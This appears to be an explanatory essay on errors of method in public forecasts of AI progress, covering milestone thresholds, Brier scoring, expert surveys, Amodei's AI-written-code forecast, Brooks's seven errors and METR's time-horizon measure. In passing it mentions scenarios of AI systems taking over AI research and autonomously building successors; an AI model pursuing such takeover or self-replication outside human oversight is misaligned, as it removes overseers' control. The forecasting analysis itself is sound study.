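# Common errors of method in public forecasts of near-term AI progress

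## The parts of an AI forecast, and what counts as an error of method

An AI forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, or what people will do with them, by some future date. Company executives, researchers, forecasting platforms and sceptics all publish forecasts, and government officials and investors plan around them. These forecasts disagree widely, partly because of real uncertainty about the technology. A good part of the disagreement, though, comes from mistakes that both optimists and sceptics make in building their forecasts. These mistakes are easiest to study in forecasts that look only a few years ahead, because many of those can be checked soon.

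### From milestone to date

In this invented example, a translation agency wants to know when it can stop paying editors to check machine translations of long contracts. The milestone, meaning the event whose date the forecaster wants, is a machine translation of a whole contract that needs no correction. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, so the forecaster picks a measurable indicator, the average number of pages a system translates before it makes a mistake that an editor would have to fix. In January 2027 the best system manages 5 pages. The figure has been doubling every six months, and the forecaster's curve is the assumption that it will keep doing so. A typical contract runs to 80 pages, so the forecaster picks 80 as the threshold, the value of the indicator that stands for the milestone. The curve reaches 80 in January 2029, which gives the date. Finally, the forecaster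 states the uncertainty, say a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by then.

The arithmetic behind the curve is the doubling formula:

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/T)

Here H0 is the starting value, T the doubling time and t the time elapsed. After 24 months the formula gives 5 · 2^(24/6) = 5 · 16 = 80 pages. The wait to reach a threshold equals the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. Raising the threshold from 80 pages to 160 therefore adds one doubling, or six months. If the doubling time is nine months instead of six, the wait for 80 pages increases from 24 months to 36.

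Forecasters usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 5 to 10 is as long as the step from 40 to 80. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, which is easy to read and to extend with a ruler. But a small gap between a point and the line can hide a large difference in the quantity.

Most indicators in AI come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of exam questions from dozens of subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that MMLU scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several leading models by 2024, with human experts at about 90%. A percentage cannot keep doubling, so the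 formula above suits it badly. Partly for that reason, many forecasters now prefer an indicator with no ceiling, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability.

### A missed forecast and a faulty one

An error of method is a fault in how someone reached a forecast, whether or not the forecast came true. In the translation example, the forecaster made one by choosing a threshold that does not match the milestone. A system that averages 80 pages between mistakes will still make a mistake in most 80-page contracts (about 63% of them, if mistakes fall at random). For nine in ten contracts to have no mistakes, the average would have to reach roughly 760 pages, which happens in August 2030 on the same curve. If the doubling time happened to fall to 3.3 months, clean contracts would arrive in January 2029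 as forecast, even though the forecaster had used the wrong threshold.

The reverse case is more common. A careful forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and it happens. This alone is not an error, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The forecaster should instead be judged on calibration, which means that over many forecasts, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen.

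The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each yes-or-no question, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Take ten questions, of which two came true. One forecaster said 20% every time, the other 90%:

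20% forecaster: (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16

90% forecaster: (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.65

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the second forecaster did much worse than a person who claimed to know nothing. But on the two events that happened, the second forecaster scored 0.01 and the first 0.64, so an audience that remembers only those two events will trust the wrong forecaster.

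The same arithmetic applies to published forecasts about AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. If AI solves one by then, a 30% forecast scores 0.49 and an 81% forecast scores 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.09 and 0.66. One outcome cannot show whether the worse forecast rested on an error of method, because that depends on the experts' reasons in 2025.

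The larger questions have no outcomes yet, so nobody has a track record on them. Many public forecasts, for example, concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has been well calibrated on short-term questions, but according to the review, that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events. That leaves the reasoning as the main thing a reader can check.

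### Where public forecasts come from

Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends. They also discuss scenarios and the behaviour of companies. (Language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction and checking, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as a final authority on any figure.) The methods differ in which parts of a forecast they show.

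Surveys report dates and probabilities, but not the indicator, curve and threshold that respondents had in mind. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some of the 13-year shift may be a genuine response to new evidence. It seems hard to tell how much without knowing how the respondents reasoned.

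Forecasting panels question a selected group, often repeatedly, while crowd platforms and prediction markets are open to anyone. Both can react faster than an annual survey. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platforms have to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. These criteria narrow what is being forecast, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' dates earlier.

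Readers can inspect every step of a forecasting model based on computing power. The researcher Ajeya Cotra published the most influential one in 2020. It compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Its median date was around 2050, and later analysts who used newer trend data got about 2030. The model's openness is a virtue, but modest changes to the brain estimates can move the forecast date by decades.

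In trend extrapolation, the indicator and the curve are explicit, but the threshold is usually the weak part because no one knows which test score or task length would amount to general intelligence. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, a detailed story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about AI systems taking over AI research, links many such steps into one sequence of events. Planners can use a scenario they think improbable, much as defence ministries prepare for wars they do not expect, but this is different from treating its dates as settled predictions.

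Company leaders usually give a milestone and a date, with little to connect them. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Leaders' access to unreleased systems is a reason to listen to them, but they also have products to sell and capital to raise. Some observers treat the industry's investment, more than $300 billion a year by the review's count, as independent evidence for short timelines. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most are often the ones making the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims cannot confirm each other.

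### Simon's prediction and the study of past forecasts

The most quoted failed forecast in the field is by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, who predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found it in an essay from 1960. No machine was close to this by either deadline, 1980 or 1985.

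In the same passage, Simon argued that people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible work on rough ground, in some kinds of loosely structured problem-solving, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions about the division of work between people and machines had held up remarkably well. So Simon got much of the economics right, even though he was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do. His famous sentence gives a milestone and a date, but no probability and no test of whether machines had got halfway.

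Simon was not typical either, so histories that quote the boldest founders give a poor picture of what the profession believed. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the stated year if the predictor gave a 50% chance. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts. They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts', and that both resembled the 15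 predictions that had already failed. They also found little support for the popular idea that predictors expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a label for how a person arrived at the prediction, roughly whether it relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, as a label for whether the person was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that open data had made it possible.

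A second objection is that failed predictions are a biased sample, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1990 half of all predictors said ten years and half said thirty. By 2012 only the ten-year predictions could have failed, however good or bad either group's reasoning was. Failed predictions therefore always include a disproportionate share of short ones, so a resemblance between them and the full set of predictions cannot show that recent forecasts share the old faults.

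The remaining evidence is weaker. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictors by occupation, 54% of the predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. He still saw a preference for that range in both groups, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, cutting it from 95 entries to 65, and reported in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that people who volunteer a prediction in public name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. That last finding seems the most useful for a reader of today's news, since most predictions in the news are volunteered.

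### Brooks's seven errors

In September 2017 Brooks, who had run a large AI laboratory at MIT, published a list of mistakes in predicting AI that is still widely useful. Brooks (2017) argued that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They imagine future machines as magic, with no limits that anyone could test. When a machine performs one task, they assume it has the broad competence of a person who can do the same. They take words like "learn" and "understand" to mean the same thing for machines as for humans. They assume that exponential growth will continue, and they picture one new invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world. They also expect new technology to spread as fast as a software update.

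Brooks's warning about exponentials is still sound method. His example was the storage on a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. Customers could already carry all their music, so demand for more storage disappeared. But Brooks also argued that AI had no such regularity to extend, and that the success of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was an isolated event. Those claims have held up poorly. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and performance has improved with it with surprising consistency.

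Brooks was closer on deployment. A driverless van covered 20 kilometres of German motorway in 1987, and he thought real deployment could take four to six decades from then. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. If that counts as real deployment, it arrived just short of four decades after the van's drive. His 2017 remark that there was still no path to deployment at scale is out of date, but his general point that deployment is slow stands.

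Brooks's examples of what machines could not do have aged worst. In 2017 a program that correctly labelled a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not say what shape a Frisbee was or whether a person could eat one. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily. Brooks also wrote that no program understood a one-page piece of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Sarma and colleagues report that by December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. Inferring general competence from a single performance, the error that the Frisbee example illustrated, is still a risk because current systems remain uneven across tasks. But a list of present failures is poor evidence about timing, because it gives the starting point without the rate of change.

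The remaining items are harder to score. The rule against magic is sound, because a claim that no evidence could count against is not a forecast. The saying about the short run and the long run has nearly the same defect, because it fits almost any history unless the length of each is specified. Brooks has held his own forecasts to a stricter standard. In January 2018 he published tables of dated predictions, and he reviewed them every New Year. He retired the tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), partly because few dated events remained and partly because many things had gone in directions nobody had expected.

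## Forecasting a milestone that has no agreed test

Brooks could review his predictions every New Year because he had predicted dates for events that other people could check. Many public forecasts give a date for something looser, such as "AGI", AI that is "smarter than any human", or AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that "join the workforce". The error is to word a milestone so loosely that people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has happened.

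AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known forecasts. It marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. By the end of that year many programmers were handing whole tasks to coding agents, but no agent held a job as an employee does. Someone who accepts both facts could score Altman's forecast either way. The one hit was a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. A Google DeepMind system settled the bet that year by scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold.

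A milestone can also be defined fairly precisely and still be hard to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. No company is likely to run that experiment, so the forecasters need indirect signs. They had been using time horizons, but they admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they added two other indicators, revenue and the speedup that AI gives to engineers at the leading companies. More evidence of this kind should narrow the disagreement, and an outsider could ask the company's managers which they would give up. But evidence alone cannot settle whether a system is "smarter than any human", because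 someone first has to decide how to weigh, for example, a gold medal in mathematics against a failure to fix a bug that an experienced engineer could have fixed.

### Ninety percent of which code?

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

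The window for the 90% therefore ran from June to September 2025, and the deadline for the more tentative follow-up was March 2026. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, so his forecast was about who writes the code, not that nine in ten programmers would have nothing to do. He gave an exact percentage and exact dates, but never said whose code he meant or at what stage to count it.

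The forecast has its best chance of being right at Amodei's own company, where staff build the tool and have every reason to use it. By Anthropic's figures, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged. Both later figures are from 2026, but if the share was still in the eighties that May, it was presumably lower in September 2025. On this reading, Amodei was right about the direction but eight to fourteen months late. His forecast of "essentially all" code by March 2026 was also wrong.

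A count of all professional code would have to include banks, hospitals and government departments, many of which keep their code private. But the whole profession could have reached 90% by September 2025 only if ordinary employers were ahead of Anthropic, which seems very unlikely. The forecast almost certainly failed on this reading too, though it is unclear by how much. Anthropic's figure for November 2026 is a poor guide to whether everyone else has caught up.

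It also matters whether one counts the lines that AI suggests or the lines that programmers keep. Suppose that in one week at a software firm an AI tool produces 1,000 lines. The programmers keep 400 of them and type another 100 themselves:

AI share of lines produced: 1,000 / 1,100 = 91%

AI share of lines kept: 400 / 500 = 80%

The same week passes the 90% test on the first count but fails it on the second. Anthropic's figures are for approved or merged code, so they are closer to the second. Counting suggestions would bring the date forward, possibly into 2025, but nobody can check this without knowing how many lines programmers threw away. Counting suggestions is also a poor reading of the forecast, because a tool could raise its share by producing more bad code.

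Measures of work produce different results again. In August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. In November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, or 85% of the total if an agent's day counts the same as a person's. A reader could find support for saying that AI had taken over anything from about a quarter to more than 90% of the work.

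AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed, which seems right on every reading supported by evidence. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced roughly as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two. That margin is fair for a long trend, but if it were applied to a forecast of three to six months, almost any outcome would fall within it.

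### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

A milestone's wording affects the dates people give as well as the grading afterwards. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both milestones require only that this be feasible, not that employers have adopted the machines.

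The survey's 2047 date was for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For all occupations, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Both sets of answers assumed that science would continue without major disruption. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

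AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace reports a 15% response rate in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods. The respondents may therefore not resemble the whole profession, but that doesn't explain why two random groups of them gave such different dates. She also notes that answers in earlier rounds depended on other details of framing, so some respondents give a probability for a fixed year and others give a year for a fixed probability.

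The gap already existed in the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the median answer for full automation of labor was 100 years and the combined forecast for machines that could do every task was 45 years. In the 2022 survey, the date for all occupations was 2164, about a century after the date for all tasks. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts gave a headline date of 2059 and acknowledged that this left out the question about occupations. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) proposed combining the two questions, which changes the headline date substantially.

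Sarma and colleagues explain the later date differently, arguing that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a sensible reason for a gap, but the survey's definition doesn't require deployment. Many respondents may have assumed that it did, or the word "task" may have made them think of a chess problem and "occupation" of a surgeon or a judge.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Readers need to know which milestone "sooner" refers to, because the previous survey's forecasts for the two milestones were 69 years apart. The respondents answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

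The forecast date also depends on who answers. Epoch AI, a research group, examined a set of forecasts for 2025 whose participants had considered the "every task" milestone in almost the same words. Half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date. Most were early in their careers and worried about AI risk, so the difference may come largely from who took part. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* apparently describes the same forecasters but gives the milestone as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. That wording leaves out physical work, so anyone who takes the 2030 date from there attaches it to an easier milestone than the one the participants considered.

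### What the dates of 2026 refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster, a person selected for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It could still fail at a tenth of a lawyer's useful desk tasks, so this definition falls short of full automation even for office jobs.

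The milestone counts as reached when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, which may be some time after it first appears. The dates also assume that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than the median date suggests:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance given arrival before 2100 must be 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). The experts' figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but a report that "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" would still put the date several years too early. The institute's post is also not entirely consistent about the milestone, since a footnote describes it as outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority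 of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

Using a panel as the judge had already caused one mistake. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for AI in 2030. It then reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as the probability that the scenario would happen. But a panelist could be sure it would not happen and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out. The 2026 question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

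Patel had earlier predicted that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in November 2026. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this forecast under a heading about superintelligence by 2030, though "superintelligence" often means ability far beyond the best humans.

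Later that month, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. His date is ten years after Patel's, but it is for automating work, while Patel's is for matching experts. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. This forecast is the one comparable to Patel's, and it still shows a real disagreement.

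Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a narrower milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", even earlier, in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Forecast | Date | What has to happen |
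|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2047 (50% chance) | Machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |
| AI researchers in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2116 (50% chance) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
| Experts in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, by a definition limited to non-physical work |
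| Superforecasters in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 (median, if before 2100) | The same |
| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 (median) | Full automation |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | During 2027 ("likely") | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI |

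The year 2047 appears twice, but for different events and under different conditions, so the match is not evidence that researchers and superforecasters agree. News coverage can blur such differences further. In November 2026 the news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline about superintelligent AI arriving as soon as the following year. A reader cannot tell from the headline alone whether "superintelligent AI" means an automated AI researcher or a machine that outperforms everyone at everything.

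### The case for loose terms

Some vagueness is defensible. Workers and governments want to know when AI will be able to take over most intellectual work, and "AGI" is a convenient name for that. Few of them care about the share of merged lines of code that AI wrote. A system can also pass a narrow test without having the ability people had in mind. For example, a company could reach 90% AI-written code by letting AI write long-winded programs.

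People who use the loose terms also seem to understand each other fairly well. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in relatively similar ways, although they disagreed widely about when such an event would happen and how fast. Even a vague forecast can show that a forecaster has changed their mind, provided they keep using the term in the same sense. FutureSearch relied on this when it charted how several forecasters' AGI dates had moved. It applied one definition to all of them (AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans), but admitted that for some this was "a bit of a stretch".

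These seem like good reasons to use a loose term for the subject of a forecast, but a loose term does not help anyone decide whether the forecast came true. People who agree about typical cases can still disagree about a system that outperforms most lawyers on tests but makes a serious mistake in one contract in twenty. A forecaster can keep the loose term as a title and put resolution criteria underneath, with several tests if one would be too easy to pass. Another option is a panel vote like the Forecasting Research Institute's, which allows for a broad concept and still produces an answer, though the answer depends on who is on the panel.

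### Rewriting one forecast

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor", according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This forecast is more specific than most, but it still has no test that outsiders could use to grade it. Because it says "could", it might be true even if no one has tried to have a system build its successor. "Autonomously" does not specify how much people may help, and a "successor" might be a new model or a lightly retrained copy.

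By 31 December 2028, an AI system builds a more capable successor, under these conditions:

- The developer gives the system a computing budget and a written goal of at most one page. After that, no person writes code, selects data, chooses experiments or gives advice. People may repair hardware or stop the run.
- The system trains the new model from scratch.
- The new model beats the system that built it on at least 70% of a set of tests. An outside evaluator chooses these before the run and keeps them secret from the developer and both models.
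- The evaluator publishes a confirmation by 30 June 2029. Without one, the forecast counts as false.

Forecasters can check such criteria by applying them to past events. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an automated research pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. This would not count, because the pipeline did not produce a better version of the system that ran it. The 26% of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed largely on its own would not count either, because people supervised it and did much of the rest. If an optimist and a sceptic disagreed about either case, the criteria would need clearer wording.

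The new version is also harder to satisfy than Clark's. A company might have a system that could build its successor but decide, for safety reasons, never to let it try. If Clark's 60% is right, and there is a 50% chance that a company with such a system would run the test in time and pass it, the probability of the new version is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%. Clark could publish both numbers so that, if no test took place, readers would not mistake a company's caution for a lack of ability.

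## Treating a benchmark score as the ability it stands for

A forecaster with a clear milestone still has to measure progress towards it, usually with a benchmark. In the translation example, suppose the agency had counted pages between mistakes on news articles because those were easier to collect. It would then have forecast progress on news articles rather than contracts. Contracts have longer sentences and less common vocabulary, and the agency would have learned how much this mattered only after dismissing its editors.

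Forecasters make this error when they project a benchmark score into the future as though it were the ability itself, without checking the benchmark's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability people take it to measure. A score can overstate a system's ability if the developer trained the system on similar questions, and can understate it if, for example, the answer key contains mistakes.

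The time horizon is the best example of this error to study because so much now depends on it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart of time horizons with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. METR, a non-profit, publishes its data, and some of the most useful criticism comes from its own staff.

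### How METR builds a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures.

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer that marks an answer as a success or a failure. METR pays engineers to make timed attempts, typically about four per task. It excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's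 figure instead.

METR then gives an AI system the same instructions, lets it attempt each task several times without help, and applies the same scorer. The time the AI takes does not count. For each system METR fits this curve:

log(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log2(t)

Here t is the number of minutes the task takes people, and p is the system's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher a, and b is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles.

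The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.5. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log2(t) = a/b. At 80% the odds are 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. For an invented system with a = 4.8 and b = 0.6:

50% horizon: log2(t) = 4.8 / 0.6 = 8, so t = 256 minutes

80% horizon: log2(t) = (4.8 − 1.386) / 0.6 = 5.69, so t ≈ 52 minutes

This system has a 50% horizon of more than four hours, but its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. The curve that gives this horizon also implies that the system fails about 8% of 15-minute tasks and completes about 24% of 16-hour ones.

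METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) puts the resulting doubling time at about four months. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not force the points to lie along a line. The steady growth is therefore a real finding about these tasks.

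### Misreadings of the horizon

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, published a note for METR on common mistakes about time horizons. One is to think that a system with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. The five hours are how long the tasks take a person. The system succeeds at about half of such tasks, and usually works much faster than a person would.

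People also overestimate how precise the number is. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR found the interval by recalculating the horizon many times on random samples of its tasks. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because an overly easy task suite raises every system's estimate. Even so, Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

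Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a system with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on those tasks. Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

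In some kinds of work the horizon has little meaning, because a task's length barely predicts whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where the correlation was low. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a low correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even in software, OpenAI found no correlation between models' success on freelance programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which ought to track the hours involved. Kwa said he still did not know why.

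Running a system again after a failure also helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, would give at least one success 97% of the time. But if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data should have been unanimous, either all successes or all failures. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 83% were. Much of the uncertainty at the horizon is therefore about which tasks a system can do.

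A model's time horizon is not the length of task that is safe to delegate to it. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

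The 80% horizon, which a cautious reader might prefer, comes from the same two-parameter curve. If a system improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and can pass lower through the short tasks, so the 80% horizon can fall even though the system got no worse at any task. Moss argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. A 99% horizon can't yet be measured. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

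Very long horizons are hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A "three-year horizon" could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. When Kwa wrote, METR had no tasks with back-and-forth between the AI and a person, so he saw no right answer.

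The most serious doubt about construct validity for software concerns the choice of tasks. METR needs tasks that a program can mark, and AI companies can train their models on the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for correct answers, works best where checking is automatic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work with less checkable results may not have sped up as much. A forecaster who applies METR's slope to management or legal advice assumes that progress there has sped up just as much. Companies' records of their own internal work raise a similar doubt about software, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses them to argue that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

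### Equal multiples are not equal gains

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured a doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

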